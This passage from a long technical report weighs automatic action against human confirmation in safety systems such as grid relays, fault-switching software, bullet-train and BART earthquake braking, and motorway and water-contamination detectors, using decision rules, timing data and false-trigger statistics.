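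Another remedy is to switch the system on only when the event is likely. If both of the year's events fall within 30 high-risk days, and the system runs only on those days, false triggers drop from 53 to about four and the share of triggers that are real rises to 31% (author's calculation). PG&E's fast-trip settings and the arming of remedial action schemes use this idea. Operators have to predict the dangerous periods correctly, because the system offers no protection outside them.

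Whether to act on a trigger depends on how much harm would come from responding to a false one or ignoring a real one, as well as on how often triggers are real. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that responding to every signal is expensive when most are false, but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless.

### The rule for acting or waiting

A designer can have a system act as soon as it triggers or have it ask a person to confirm first. The choice depends on the following quantities. Costs can be in any unit, such as thousands of dollars, and the example values are invented.

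| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that the event is real, given that the system has triggered | 0.5 or 0.6 |
| C | Cost of acting on a false trigger | 10 |
| r | Share of false triggers that the person stops | 0.8 |
| m | Share of real triggers that the person wrongly rejects | 0.02 |
| L(0) | Loss in a real event if the system acts at once | 0 |
| L(t) | Loss if the action comes after the person's delay, t | 5 |
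| L(never) | Loss if nobody acts | 100 |

If the system acts at once, the average loss per trigger is pL(0) + (1 − p)C. If it waits, real events cost more because the action comes late or never, but only the false triggers that the person fails to stop lead to a false action. The average loss is then p[(1 − m)L(t) + mL(never)] + (1 − p)(1 − r)C. Subtracting one from the other gives the rule. Human confirmation is better when

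(1 − p)rC > p[(1 − m)L(t) + mL(never) − L(0)]

The left side is the harm the person prevents by stopping false actions. The right side is the extra harm in real events when the person delays or wrongly rejects an action.

With the example values and p = 0.5, the left side is 0.5 × 0.8 × 10 = 4. The right side is 0.5 × (0.98 × 5 + 0.02 × 100) = 3.45, so waiting is better. If p rises to 0.6, the left side falls to 3.2 and the right side rises to 4.14, so the system should act at once. The two sides are equal at p = 0.54 (author's calculations).

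The rule resembles one that Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000) proposed in *Human versus automation in responding to failures* for choosing between a person and a machine. Their criterion compares the misses and false alarms expected from each, weighted by how harmful those errors are and how likely a failure is. The rule here has a separate term for the person's delay, because on a fast network the delay can cause most of the harm.

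Changing one value at a time moves the break-even point a long way (author's calculations):

| Change to the example | Wait for a person if p is below |
|---|---|
| None | 54% |
| Delay does little harm: L(t) = 1 | 73% |
| Delay does great harm: L(t) = 50 | 14% |
| Person stops fewer false triggers: r = 0.4 | 37% |
| Person rejects more real ones: m = 0.1 | 36% |
| False action costs more: C = 100 | 92% |
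| False action costs less: C = 2 | 19% |

At the river intake, polluted water takes about half an hour to reach the valve, so waiting up to ten minutes for a person to answer adds no loss, and L(t) equals L(0). The only harm from asking is that the person may wrongly reject a real trigger. With the other values unchanged, waiting is better unless p is above 80%.

A branch on a power line is the opposite case, because the fault may already have started a fire by the time a person approves the action. If the delay makes the action useless, the loss from acting after it, L(t), equals the loss from never acting, L(never). Requiring human confirmation is then worse than switching the automatic system off, because the person would still approve some responses to false alarms.

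Acting without waiting for a person can be worthwhile even when p is low. In the base-rate example, under 4% of triggers were real. With C = 10 and r = 0.8, acting at once is still better if waiting adds more than about 212 to the loss in a real event, roughly 21 times the loss from a false action (author's calculation). An earthquake warning for trains could plausibly meet this condition, since a false trigger delays passengers by minutes and a derailment can kill them.

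One compromise, based on the table's last row, is to act first and let a person reverse the action. If staff can quickly undo a false action, C falls and acting at once becomes better than waiting at a much lower p. This works for slowing a train, but not for tripping a Californian power line, which takes hours to reset manually.

The answer can also differ from one trigger to the next. Xie and colleagues describe the Shiryaev algorithm, which updates the probability that an event has begun after every reading. A controller could act alone when that probability is above the break-even point and ask a person when it is lower but still worrying. But the algorithm needs an estimate of how often events occur, and it is as vulnerable to a drifting sensor as CUSUM is.

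### Which terms are hard to measure

The term r is probably the easiest to estimate, because false triggers are often common. A system with 53 false triggers a year soon produces enough cases to estimate how many a person would have stopped, provided that someone later establishes which triggers were false.

The same difficulty applies to p. When a patrol finds no hazard on a tripped line, it cannot tell whether the trigger was false or a branch touched the line and fell clear. Real events are also rare. If a network has ten in five years, the true average could plausibly be anywhere from about one to almost four a year (author's calculation).

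Because real events are rare, m is even harder to estimate. If staff correctly approved all ten of those events, they might still wrongly reject up to 26% of real triggers in the long run, at 95% confidence. Showing that m is below 2% would take about 150 correct approvals in a row, or 75 years at two events a year (author's calculations). Drills provide more cases, but people in a drill may be expecting an alarm. Human error rates measured in other settings can narrow the range, though they may not apply to a particular control room.

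A person can also go wrong in several ways. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, summarises work by Curry and Gai that divides the response to a failure into detection, identification and correction. Operators can make errors at any of these steps when they misunderstand the system. An operator might notice a real problem, mistake it for a sensor fault and reject the action. A single value for m does not distinguish these errors, although each needs a different remedy.

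m also depends on p. According to UT Austin's lecture, frequent false alarms can lead people to disable or ignore a detector. If p is 0.3 and the other values are as in the original example, the left side is 5.6 and the right side is 2.07, so waiting is clearly better. But if staff have come to dismiss 20% of real triggers after repeated false alarms, the right side rises to 7.2 and acting at once is better (author's calculation). Frequent false alarms therefore strengthen the case for a human check but also make that check less reliable.

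The average loss from waiting for a person depends heavily on the slowest responses, so a designer cannot calculate it from the average response time alone. Suppose a valve must close within 60 seconds, and staff take 20 seconds half the time and 80 seconds the other half. Their average of 50 seconds meets the deadline, but half of their responses come too late.

L(never) is hard to observe once the system is working. If a breaker opens and no fire starts, nobody can be sure there would have been one otherwise. Engineers have to estimate the loss from events before the system was installed, from similar networks without such a system, or from simulations. The estimate matters most where the possible loss is very large. In the original example, with p = 0.5, raising L(never) from 100 to 200 makes acting at once better than waiting, even though the person wrongly rejects only one real trigger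 in fifty.

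## How much time does removing the human step save?

Removing the human step saves several minutes when a utility reroutes power around a fault, and a few seconds to about half a minute when a railway slows its trains for an earthquake. The comparison barely applies to a protection relay, because no operator could open a breaker in a fraction of a second.

The U.S. Department of Energy's *Fault Location, Isolation, and Service Restoration Technologies Reduce Outage Impact and Duration* (2014) provides the best direct comparison, covering five American utilities. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *ICE Calculator Case Study Overview* adds a sixth, EPB in Chattanooga, and the news site Nordot gives braking times for Japan's bullet trains. The table lists their figures alongside those for equipment described earlier.

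| Response | Does a person approve it? | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jim Bridger's scheme operates | No | Under 1/60 of a second | *Upgrading PacifiCorp's Jim Bridger RAS to Include Wind Generation* |
| A line on fast-trip settings cuts out | No | Within 1/10 of a second | CPUC |
| A distance relay waits before a zone 2 trip | No | 0.2–0.5 seconds | GE Vernova |
| A bullet train applies its emergency brake | No | 1.3 seconds on average | Nordot |
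| EPB's switches isolate a fault and reroute power | No | 1–2 seconds | Oak Ridge National Laboratory |
| A BART train slows from 70 to 27 miles per hour | No | About 20 seconds | BART |
| Automatic switching reroutes power at other utilities | No | Under 1 minute | U.S. Department of Energy |
| An operator approves the same switching | Yes | Can take 5 minutes or more | U.S. Department of Energy |
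| A crew switches one line by hand after a storm | People do it all | About 3 crew-hours | Oak Ridge National Laboratory |

These times do not all cover the same interval. The bullet-train figure ends when the brake comes on, before the train has slowed, while BART's covers only the slowing.

### Rerouting power around a fault

A feeder is a line that carries power from a substation to a district. After a lasting fault on a feeder, the restoration software described earlier can isolate the damaged section and reconnect customers outside it. In some control rooms it does this automatically, while in others an operator has to approve the plan first.

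The U.S. Department of Energy collected results from 266 of these operations between April 2013 and March 2014. The utilities estimated what would have happened without the technology and compared that with what did happen:

| Type of switching | Measure | Estimated without the technology | Actual | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator-approved | Customers interrupted | 230,388 | 148,917 | 35% |
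| Automatic | Customers interrupted | 231,799 | 104,781 | 55% |
| Operator-approved | Customer-minutes without power | 15.0 million | 7.9 million | 47% |
| Automatic | Customer-minutes without power | 20.7 million | 9.8 million | 53% |

The department's headline totals are 270,000 fewer customers interrupted and 38 million fewer minutes. By the author's calculation, the rows above add up to savings of only about 208,000 customers and 18 million minutes, but they do reproduce the department's overall percentages, so the percentages are safer to rely on than the totals.

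Automatic switching looks much better on the first measure and only slightly better on the second. Most of the difference probably arises because the industry counts a customer as interrupted only if the power stays off for at least five minutes, about as long as an operator-approved operation can take.

Suppose a fault would cut off 100 customers for 90 minutes, and switching can reconnect 55 of them by another route. If software does this in one minute, only 45 customers count as interrupted, a reduction of 55%. If an operator approves the same plan and power returns after six minutes, all 100 count and the reduction is zero. Yet the total time without power falls by 54% in the first case and 51% in the second (author's calculation). Many states tie utilities' financial incentives to reliability statistics built on these counts. A utility can improve those statistics considerably by cutting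 the switching time from six minutes to four, a change its customers would barely notice.

The operators' 35% also shows that approval did not always take five minutes. Either the operators often took less time, or automatic devices on the line had already spared some customers.

Customer-minutes are the fairer measure, but the six-point gap in them is also weak evidence, because the two modes weren't assigned at random. CenterPoint Energy, which serves the Houston area, required an operator to validate every plan. Duke Energy, Pepco Holdings and Southern Company had automated the whole sequence, and NSTAR in Massachusetts switched to full automation during 2013. The operator-approved figures therefore come mostly from Houston, perhaps with some early NSTAR events, and the automatic figures come from everywhere else.

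The feeders also differed. Pepco Holdings installed its equipment on its worst-performing feeders, while CenterPoint's upgrades included central Houston and the refineries and chemical plants along the ship channel. By the utilities' own estimates, without the technology, a customer who lost power would have waited about 65 minutes in the operator-approved group and 89 minutes in the automatic group (author's calculation).

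The result depends heavily on those estimates. If the true figure for the operator-approved group were 12% higher than the estimate, its reduction in customer-minutes would also be 53% and the two modes would tie (author's calculation). An error of that size is plausible, because the estimate is of how long an outage that never happened would have lasted.

NSTAR could have provided a much better test because it ran the same 166 switching loops, with the same streets and trees, first with operators approving each computed plan and then without that approval. But the department pooled NSTAR's results with those of the other utilities.

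The comparison supports the conclusion that remote-controlled switches and software to plan their use saved a lot of time even with an operator in charge. Removing the operator saved some more, probably a few percentage points of customer-minutes.

### Storms, and a cautious rollout

EPB installed 1,200 automatic switches on its main distribution circuits, and the whole system was running by spring 2012. According to Oak Ridge National Laboratory, the average customer's time without power fell from 112 to 61.8 minutes a year between 2010 and 2015, and average interruptions fell from 1.42 to 0.69. These figures exclude severe storms. There was no comparison utility, so other changes over those five years could explain part of the improvement.

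The average interruption lengthened from 78.9 to 89.6 minutes. Automation had removed many of the shorter outages from the count, and those that remained were more likely to need a repair crew.

The estimated time saved was far larger for a storm in July 2012. About 41,000 customers got their power back within five minutes, and Oak Ridge calculates that without automation each would have waited 16.8 hours. The laboratory multiplied 56 affected feeders by three crew-hours each and divided by the ten available crews. But the result is roughly when the crews would finish the last feeder. If each crew restored its feeders one after another, the average wait would be about 10 hours (author's calculation). The laboratory's $23 million estimate of the benefit uses the 16.8-hour figure, so it is probably too high as well.

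The comparison is with a crew that drives to the switches, but an operator with remote-controlled switches would also have avoided the drive. In a storm, however, faults have to wait for an operator. One person spending five minutes on each of 56 feeders would need 4 hours and 40 minutes (author's calculation), while automatic switches can work on many feeders at once. A real control room has more than one operator, but the case for automation is still stronger when faults arrive together than the average five-minute saving suggests.

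The automatic system also has to keep working while the grid around it is damaged. NSTAR found that its radio network did not reach some of the new switches well enough to control them. The utilities in the U.S. Department of Energy study listed battery failures among their most common maintenance problems. Southern Company needed 20 configurations for its feeders, but its vendors had first offered two or three.

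DTE, an American utility, is introducing the same technology in stages. It began a five-year programme in 2023 to cover all 3,300 of its feeders. According to DISTRIBUTECH's *Pioneering ADMS-FLISR Validation* (2026), the summary of a conference talk, staff first checked the software's fault locations by hand, then let it locate faults automatically, and then had it recommend how to isolate them. Recommendations for restoring power are the next stage. By February 2026 DTE had reached the third stage, so operators still decided whether to follow the software's switching plan.

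DTE tests each stage on real faults. An estimated location passes if it lies within 800 feet of the actual fault or in the same protection zone, and an isolation plan passes if it cuts off the smallest possible section. When the software gets a location or plan wrong, engineers work out whether the cause was the network model, the measurements, a field device or the algorithm. The summary gives no pass rates. DTE can go slowly because the few minutes an operator takes add little to a long outage, while a wrong switching plan could black out customers who still had power.

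### Braking before the shaking arrives

An earthquake sends out two main kinds of wave. The P-wave travels faster and rarely does damage, while the slower S-wave brings the strong shaking. A signal sent by wire from a sensor near the earthquake can reach a distant railway before either wave does.

On the bullet-train lines of East Japan Railway (JR East), the signal goes to substations, which cut the power to the overhead wire. The train detects the loss of power and applies its emergency brake. JR East's *地震発生時に新幹線をさらに早く緊急停止させます* (2023) describes two triggers that operate in parallel. One uses the P-wave to estimate the earthquake's distance, direction and size. The other measures the strength of the later S-wave directly, which takes longer but relies less on estimation.

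The earthquake warning system on the Tokaido line between Tokyo and Osaka also follows fixed rules. Ota (2023) gives the thresholds in *東海道新幹線地震防災システムにおける早期地震警報機能の強化*. A trackside seismometer triggers when acceleration reaches 40 gal (40 cm/s²), or when the shaking predicted from the P-wave reaches about level 4 on Japan's intensity scale. At 160 gal, the warning extends 120 kilometres from the sensor. Fifty of these seismometers stand about 10 kilometres apart along the track, and another 21 surround the line at a distance of 50 kilometres or more.

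In 2023, JR East was planning an upgrade for the following March, designed to cut the average time between detecting an earthquake and applying the brake from 3.9 seconds to 1.3. A train at 320 kilometres per hour would then stop about 230 metres sooner, according to Nordot. The train covers that distance at full speed in the 2.6 seconds saved.

The company expected that saving those seconds would add about four emergency stops a year to the existing 20 or so. The extra stops may be responses to real earthquakes rather than false triggers, because the brake comes on when the estimated magnitude is 5.5 or more, and many earthquakes of that size will not damage the line. Passengers on the stopped trains lose the same time in either case.

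Moving the sensors closer to the earthquake can gain much more time than faster processing. West Japan Railway (JR West) was due to start using seabed seismometers in the Nankai Trough, off Japan's southern coast, in April 2026. JR West expects them to detect some offshore earthquakes up to about 20 seconds earlier (*山陽新幹線早期地震検知警報システムに活用する海底地震計情報の追加について*, 2026), nearly eight times what JR East gained from faster processing. Similarly, at the river intake, moving the sensor upstream gained far more time than speeding up the controller.

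### What the seconds achieve

The magnitude 9 earthquake of March 2011 tested both of JR East's triggers. The coastal seismometer at Kinkazan detected the P-wave first, but its estimate of the earthquake was too low to stop the trains. The Japan Transport Safety Board's *Train Derailment Accident in the premises of Sendai station* (2013) explains that the power went off only when the S-wave passed 120 gal at the sensor. That was about 14 seconds after Japan's weather agency issued a public warning. By then, an inspector on a test train near Sendai had read the warning on his phone and braced himself.

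The automatic brake on that test train came on at 72 kilometres per hour, just before the main shaking arrived. Fifteen seconds later, the train had slowed to about 14 kilometres per hour when one of its ten cars derailed. At that speed it had about 4% of the kinetic energy it had at 72. Nobody was hurt, and the Board considers it probable that the low speed limited the damage, along with guides that kept the derailed car near the track.

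The driver felt the shaking and saw the stop signal at the same moment, and he braked at once. If braking had depended on him and he had taken two seconds to react, it would have started about three and a half seconds later, and the train would have derailed at about 28 kilometres per hour instead of 14 (author's calculation), still far below 72.

The advantage was larger for faster trains further from the earthquake. Two trains were running at about 270 kilometres per hour in the section where the power went off first. Their brakes came on about 10 seconds before the shaking was strong enough to require trains to stop, according to the Government of Japan's *Lessons from Disasters*. A driver would have had no reason to brake until the shaking arrived. The Japan Transport Safety Board (2017) found that in the Kumamoto earthquake of April 2016, the driver of an empty bullet train applied the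 emergency brake only after he felt the jolts.

Ten seconds of braking is not enough to stop a train, though. At the rate the test train slowed, it takes a train from 270 to about 230 kilometres per hour and cuts its energy by roughly a quarter (author's calculation). The ten other trains moving between stations in the hardest-hit stretch all stopped without derailing, and seven of them had been travelling at 238 kilometres per hour or more. Early braking helped, but it is unclear from the record how much of the outcome was due to braking, the strengthened structures or luck.

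Stopping a train before strong shaking begins does not always prevent a derailment. In March 2022, a bullet train running at about 154 kilometres per hour in Miyagi Prefecture lost power, braked automatically and stopped before the driver felt the earthquake's strong shaking, according to the Japan Transport Safety Board's *鉄道事故調査報告書* (2024). Investigators later counted 60 derailed axles out of 68. None of the 78 people on board was hurt (The Japan Times, 2022). Because the train had already stopped, more warning could not have slowed it further. From autumn 2027, JR East plans to fit dampers that reduce sideways movement and can cut the risk of derailment by up to about half, according to its *日本初 新幹線に地震による脱線リスクを低減する新たなダンパを導入* (2026).

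### BART takes the person out

BART removed the human step and added distant sensors at different times, so the time saved by each change is easier to separate. For years its trackside sensors only rang a bell in the control centre, and a supervisor decided whether to radio the train operators to make an emergency stop. In 2011 BART set the trains to slow automatically when its own sensors detected shaking, which saved the time for the decision and the radio call but gave no advance warning. A year later it added early-warning data from distant seismic stations.

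In 2012, Kevin Copley, one of the system's managers, told BART, "We're now taking the person out of the loop." He was describing an earthquake directly under the network, where removing the human delay is the only way to save time. The system slowed the trains automatically, but supervisors still decided whether to bring them to a full stop.

There is little real-world evidence from BART. When a magnitude 6.0 earthquake struck near Napa in 2014, the system activated correctly, but it was 3:20 in the morning and no trains were running. BART also triggers the system with a simulated earthquake every three months while passengers are travelling. These drills show that the trains slow down, but not what harm slowing prevents. METRO Magazine reported that Metrolink, the commuter railway around Los Angeles, has run a similar drill in which trains slowed automatically to 20 miles per hour or less.

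The benefit of removing the supervisor depends on how much warning there is. If a BART train slows steadily, and a supervisor would have needed 20 seconds to decide and get a message through, the train's speed when the shaking arrives would be (author's calculations, with the 20 seconds invented for the example):

| Warning | Automatic braking | After a 20-second human delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70 mph | 70 mph |
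| 10 seconds | About 49 mph | 70 mph |
| 20 seconds | 27 mph | 70 mph |
| 30 seconds | 27 mph | About 49 mph |
| 40 seconds or more | 27 mph | 27 mph |

The human delay does the most harm when the warning is about 20 seconds. With 40 seconds or more, a supervisor could approve the braking and lose nothing. With no warning, both trains are moving at the same speed when the shaking starts. Twenty seconds later, the automatic train has slowed to 27 miles per hour, while the train waiting for approval has not begun to slow. BART cannot count on a long warning, so it has good reason to brake immediately every time.

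### The false alert of December 2025

A railway that brakes its trains on an earthquake warning will also brake them on a false one if the predicted shaking is strong enough. The false Nevada alert of December 2025 was based on false readings from five stations. In January 2026 USGS traced three of them to faulty communications between Reno and the centres that process the data. A fourth station had a broken seismometer, and the fifth, in a city, picked up local noise. One communications problem therefore accounted for three of the four stations that ShakeAlert requires, and the system's other safeguards did not catch the error.

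The alert probably did not slow any BART trains. ShakeAlert (2025) reports a predicted intensity of V at Carson City and only III at Sacramento, 186 kilometres from the supposed earthquake. An intensity of III is below BART's threshold for slowing trains, and its network is farther away than Sacramento. A similar malfunction at seismic stations close to San Francisco Bay could have produced a predicted intensity high enough to slow the trains.

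Robert de Groot of the ShakeAlert operations team told KQED that this was the first time the system had delivered an alert for an earthquake that did not exist. The MyShake app's team counted more than 170 real alerts since 2019. One false alert in about 171 is 0.6%, though with so few cases the long-run share could be as high as about 3% (author's calculation). Even at 3%, nearly all alerts would be real, unlike the hypothetical detector's triggers, which were mostly false.

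### After the first minute

Once the trains have slowed, a fast response matters much less. BART's *October 16* (2025) describes an October 2025 drill in which about 60 engineers were to spread out to all 50 stations and practise checking walkways, escalators and supports for damage. After an earthquake in February 2026, BART ran its trains slowly while crews inspected the track, and it told riders to expect delays of up to 20 minutes, according to Hoodline. Saving ten seconds on an inspection would make no difference to passengers, and an inspector who hurried might miss a crack.

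Feeder switching is less urgent than the relay's action but more urgent than the inspection. Once protective equipment has cut off the fault, customers beyond it are waiting for power, and each extra minute harms them about as much as the one before. Switching is still useful after a five-minute approval, which would come too late for a train about to be hit by earthquake shaking. In the earlier decision rule, the loss from a late action, L(t), is small compared with the loss from no action, L(never). Whether to keep the operator then depends mainly on how often the software's plan is wrong and how often the operator would notice.

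## How often do these systems act on a condition that is not there?

In 2024, protection equipment on the North American grid misoperated about once for every 18 times it operated. In 2022, most of the alerts from a system that detects stopped vehicles on English motorways were false. Water utilities have few real contaminations, so the main evidence on their detection systems comes from a test with simulated ones.

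### Protection on the power grid

A misoperation occurs when a protection system acts when it should not, fails to act when it should, or acts too slowly. ReliabilityFirst's *2025 RF Misoperation Assessment* (2025) gives the usual measure, misoperations as a percentage of all protection system operations. Protection systems consist mostly of relays that run on fixed logic.

NERC's *2025 State of Reliability* (2025) has the counts for the whole continent. The rates are the author's calculations from them.

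| Year | Operations | Misoperations | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 18,296 | 1,170 | 6.4% |
| 2021 | 17,454 | 1,172 | 6.7% |
| 2022 | 17,809 | 1,154 | 6.5% |
| 2023 | 17,871 | 1,118 | 6.3% |
| 2024 | 19,370 | 1,085 | 5.6% |

NERC found the drop in the misoperation rate in 2024 statistically significant, but more than half of it came from a rise in the number of operations, the rate's denominator. Compared with the average of the previous four years, misoperations fell by 6% and operations rose by 8%. If misoperations had stayed at their earlier average, the extra operations alone would have lowered the rate from 6.5% to 6.0% (author's calculation). A stormy year, with more real faults for relays to clear, can therefore lower the rate even if no relay gets better. But extra faults also give relays more chances to make mistakes, so the fall in the number of misoperations is encouraging.

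The north-eastern region shows the same effect in reverse. Its misoperation rate rose from 8.3% in 2023 to 12.3% in 2024 (author's calculation), as misoperations rose from 145 to 191 and operations fell from 1,752 to 1,559. NERC thinks operations fell because of milder conditions, better tree-trimming or investment in equipment, all of which are good for the grid. It attributes part of the rise in misoperations to flooding, more errors by generator owners, and equipment that misoperated again before its owner had fixed it. One company also changed its reporting criteria, which affects the count but not the grid itself.

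It isn't clear whether the improvement continued in 2025. NERC released its next annual report in June 2026, but the American Public Power Association's summary (2026) does not mention misoperations. The regional figures are mixed. Texas RE's *2025 Assessment of Reliability Performance for the Texas Interconnection* (2026) gives a rate of 6.0% for Texas, up from 4.6% a year earlier but below the 7.4% that NERC's counts imply for 2022. In the west, WECC counted 53 misoperations in 1,223 operations in the last quarter of 2025, or 4.3%. The Midwestern rate was near 6% in 2024, its lowest in six years, and Bernhagen, in *Addressing Misoperations Risk Through Data Quality, Outreach, and Collaboration*, expected it to stay near that level.

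None of these rates measures only false triggers, because misoperations also include failures to trip and slow trips. But *NERC MISOPS*, an Oak Ridge National Laboratory study for the U.S. Department of Energy, found that unnecessary trips were "by far the leading category" in NERC's data. The continental false-trigger rate is therefore below 5.6% of operations, though probably not far below.

A relay can trip unnecessarily during a real fault on a neighbouring line, which it should have left to other relays, or when there is no fault anywhere. Both are false triggers because the condition the relay is meant to act on is absent, but the first adds to an existing disturbance while the second starts one. In the north-eastern region, about half of misoperations have historically occurred without a fault, a share that NERC calls very high.

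### Stopped vehicles on English motorways

On an "all lane running" motorway, traffic uses the former hard shoulder, so a driver who breaks down between emergency lay-bys may have to stop in a live lane. National Highways, which runs England's motorways, installed radar to detect stopped vehicles. The software probably applies fixed rules to the radar data rather than a trained model.

National Highways set its own requirements for the system. Larkinson (2023), chief executive of the Office of Rail and Road (ORR), which monitors National Highways, restated them in a letter to the company, *Performance of stopped vehicle detection systems on smart motorways*. The table compares these requirements with ORR's findings from December 2022, reported in Highways Magazine's *Smart motorway failings 'simply unacceptable'*, and with the results ORR later published from the first tests after a software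 fix.

| Measure | Requirement | Five regions, 2022 | Three sites after the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped vehicles detected | At least 80% | 59.6–79.6% | 91–97% |
| Share of alerts that were false | At most 15% | 63.8–83.5% | 1–10% |
| Average time to detect | Under 20 seconds | 43–65 seconds in four regions | 5.8–9.7 seconds |

In 2022, operators received between two and five false alerts for every real one (author's calculation), which ORR said gave them extra work. The system also missed about a third of stopped vehicles nationally. Adjusting the threshold could not have fixed both problems, so the system needed better software or better data.

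The later figures are much better, but National Highways changed its test method at the same time as the software. According to Highways Magazine's *National Highways recalculates smart motorway tech performance*, chief executive Nick Harris said people should compare the new results with earlier data only "with significant caution". He did not say how much of the improvement came from the new method.

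After ORR pressed National Highways on this point, the company took data from before and after the upgrade at the three sites and analysed all of it with both the old and new methods. Highways Magazine's *Stopped vehicle detection hits target but 85% of testing data unusable* reports that all three measures improved under both methods. This is good evidence that the software fix worked, but it does not show that the other sites improved by as much.

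The results were less impressive after the company extended the fix to all 21 schemes. ORR reported that the system was meeting its targets nationally, but Highways Magazine found that one scheme in four still detected fewer than 80% of stopped vehicles. The worst detected 66% over a 24-hour period. When the magazine counted only vehicles detected within 20 seconds of stopping, fewer than half of the schemes reached the required rate. The average detection time can be under 20 seconds even when many detections take longer, if the rest are very quick.

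The overall detection rate can also hide poor performance in live lanes, where detection matters most. Of the stops in the test data, 80% were in emergency areas and only 20% in live lanes. A hypothetical radar that detected 90% of stopped vehicles in emergency areas could meet the 80% requirement while detecting only 40% of those in live lanes, because 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40% = 80% (author's calculation). The requirement should therefore apply to live lanes separately.

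*SVD performance worsening, new data suggests* (Ames, 2025) reported that a third of the systems tested in 2024 missed the minimum detection rate. Roadworks had limited the tests to 12 locations, so a third means four failures, compared with five among the 21 schemes in the previous round. Even if the true failure rate had not changed, a sample of 12 would include four or more failures nearly a third of the time (author's calculation), so the data are too limited to show that performance is worsening.

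### Water: adding contamination to real data

A day of observation on a motorway includes enough stopped vehicles to give a rough detection rate, but a water utility might wait decades for a serious contamination. Testers can instead take a real record of, for example, chlorine and conductivity and add the changes that a contaminant would cause. They know exactly when each simulated event begins, so they can count how many a detector catches and measure how long it takes.

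The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ran a test of this kind, the Event Detection System Challenge, and published the findings in April 2013. WaterISAC's *US EPA Water Quality Event Detection System Challenge* (2013) says the agency identified the detection software then available and let the developers train and test it on a large amount of data, including raw utility data and simulated events. Unlike most relays, these detectors could therefore adapt to a site's normal behaviour before the test.

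In a simulation of this kind, the false alarms come from real readings, which include the noise and odd behaviour of a working network. The detection rate comes from events that the testers invented, so it depends on the size and duration they chose.

A detection rate from simulated events means little unless the testers also state the size and length of those events. With one reading a second and one false trigger a month, the cumulative-sum test described earlier takes about 30 seconds to detect a shift of one standard deviation and 118 seconds to detect half that. If every simulated event lasts one minute, the detector will catch nearly all of the larger shifts and miss nearly all of the smaller ones (author's calculation). Testers could therefore make the same detector look excellent or useless by choosing the size of the simulated events.

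Counting false alarms in raw data is also difficult. An alarm with no simulated event behind it looks false, but the utility may have had a real but unnoticed problem that day. Someone has to check the operating records to rule this out, and those records may be incomplete.

The challenge is more than 13 years old, and developers may have since replaced the software it scored. A utility choosing a detector today would learn more by running it silently on its own network for a year, with simulated events added to a copy of the data.

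### The same errors in different units

Relays may well be far more accurate than the radar was, but comparing the motorway's false-alert rate of at least 64% with the grid's misoperation rate of 5.6% cannot establish this, because the two rates are shares of different things.

The grid's misoperation rate can be expressed in several ways. In 2024 there were 1,085 misoperations and 30,014 transmission circuits above 100 kilovolts. Even if every misoperation had been on one of these circuits, each circuit would have averaged only one about every 28 years. A relay that checks its line once per cycle of the alternating current makes about 50 billion checks in that time (author's calculations). The same relay could therefore be described as wrong in 5.6% of operations, once in 28 years or once in 50 billion checks.

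A third unit, false alarms per day, suits water detectors because they check continuously and rarely find a real event. A detector that takes a reading every five minutes and wrongly triggers on 1% of readings would produce about three false alarms a day (author's calculation).

The share of alerts that are false also depends on how often the real event happens, as the earlier base-rate example showed. On a road where fewer vehicles stop, a larger share of the same radar's alerts would be false.

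A fair comparison needs the number of false triggers and the number of real events per device per year for each system. The other rates can be calculated from these two numbers, the share of real events detected and the number of checks. Operators would also need the false-trigger rate to estimate how much work false alarms will create.

### How errors come to light

False triggers are usually easier to find than missed events, because a false trip leaves an open breaker that somebody has to explain. Engineers can download the relay's recording of the currents and voltages and compare it with recordings from other relays to work out whether there was a fault on the line. On motorways, testers compare the system's alerts with an independent record of what happened on the road, which is called "ground truthing".

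Investigations do not always find the cause. In Texas, 17% of misoperations in 2025 had an unknown cause, and Texas RE reports that this category grew significantly from the year before. An event's classification can also change. Texas RE gives a 2024 misoperation rate of 4.6%, while NERC's counts for the same region and year give 4.3%. Later corrections to the utilities' reports may explain the difference.

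An error can stay hidden for years if the system's actions keep turning out well. Suppose an engineer sets zone 1 of the distance relay in the earlier example to reach 60 miles instead of 40–45. The relay will trip at once for any fault on its own 50-mile line, and everyone will count these trips as correct. The mistake will become apparent only when a fault occurs in the first ten miles of the next line. If faults are equally likely on every mile, five out of six zone 1 trips will look correct (author's calculation).

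Utilities can also count doubtful responses as successes. When a patrol finds nothing on a tripped line, or water tests clean after a valve has closed, the utility cannot tell whether the trigger was false. Staff who are pleased with a cautious closure have little reason to record the trigger as false.

Missed events are even harder to count, and the count is probably most complete for the power grid and least complete for water. When a relay on the transmission grid fails to trip for a short circuit, the failure is difficult to overlook because backup equipment has to cut off a larger area. On a motorway, a driver may stop for two minutes and leave without anyone knowing. In a water network, a brief contamination can go unnoticed if nobody falls ill or takes a sample at the right time.

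Testers can estimate how many events went undetected by comparing two independent detectors. Suppose that in one day cameras find 40 stopped vehicles and radar finds 30, with 24 on both lists. The radar has found 24 of the cameras' 40, or 60%. If it finds 60% of all stopped vehicles, the true total is 30 ÷ 0.6 = 50. The two lists together contain 46 vehicles, so both detectors missed about four. But if heavy rain makes both cameras and radar less reliable, they will tend to miss the same vehicles, and the true total will be higher than 50.

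Published detection rates also leave out the times when the system is off. At many English locations, National Highways switched the technology off during roadworks to avoid interference. The system could not detect vehicles that stopped there while it was off, and the detection rate excludes them because it covers only working equipment. A rate that included every stopped vehicle would be more useful to drivers.

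### What causes the errors

NERC lists incorrect settings and relay failures as the most common causes of misoperations across North America. For 2025, Texas RE attributed 25% of misoperations in Texas to incorrect settings, logic or design, and 18% to "AC systems", the circuits that bring current and voltage measurements to the relay. Another 17% had no known cause.

A relay with a wrong setting still operates as it was set to, so testing the hardware will not reveal the error. Duplicate relays do not help if an engineer has copied the same setting to both. Once somebody finds the error, it is easy to correct, and engineers can then check every relay with similar settings.

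Newer equipment may create more opportunities for this kind of error. NERC warns that automated tools bring a growing number of interdependent rules and algorithms. *NERC MISOPS* links a significant number of misoperations to microprocessor relays, which run on software and can hold far more settings than the mechanical relays they replaced. This does not prove that microprocessor relays are less reliable, because if they make up most of the relays in service, they could account for most misoperations even if each one is more reliable than a mechanical relay.

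Sensor faults, such as a damaged wire or failed transformer, can give a relay a current or voltage reading that does not exist on the line. The false Nevada earthquake alert began in a similar way. These faults often continue until someone repairs them, so one fault can add several errors to the count, as happened with the repeat misoperations in the north-east.

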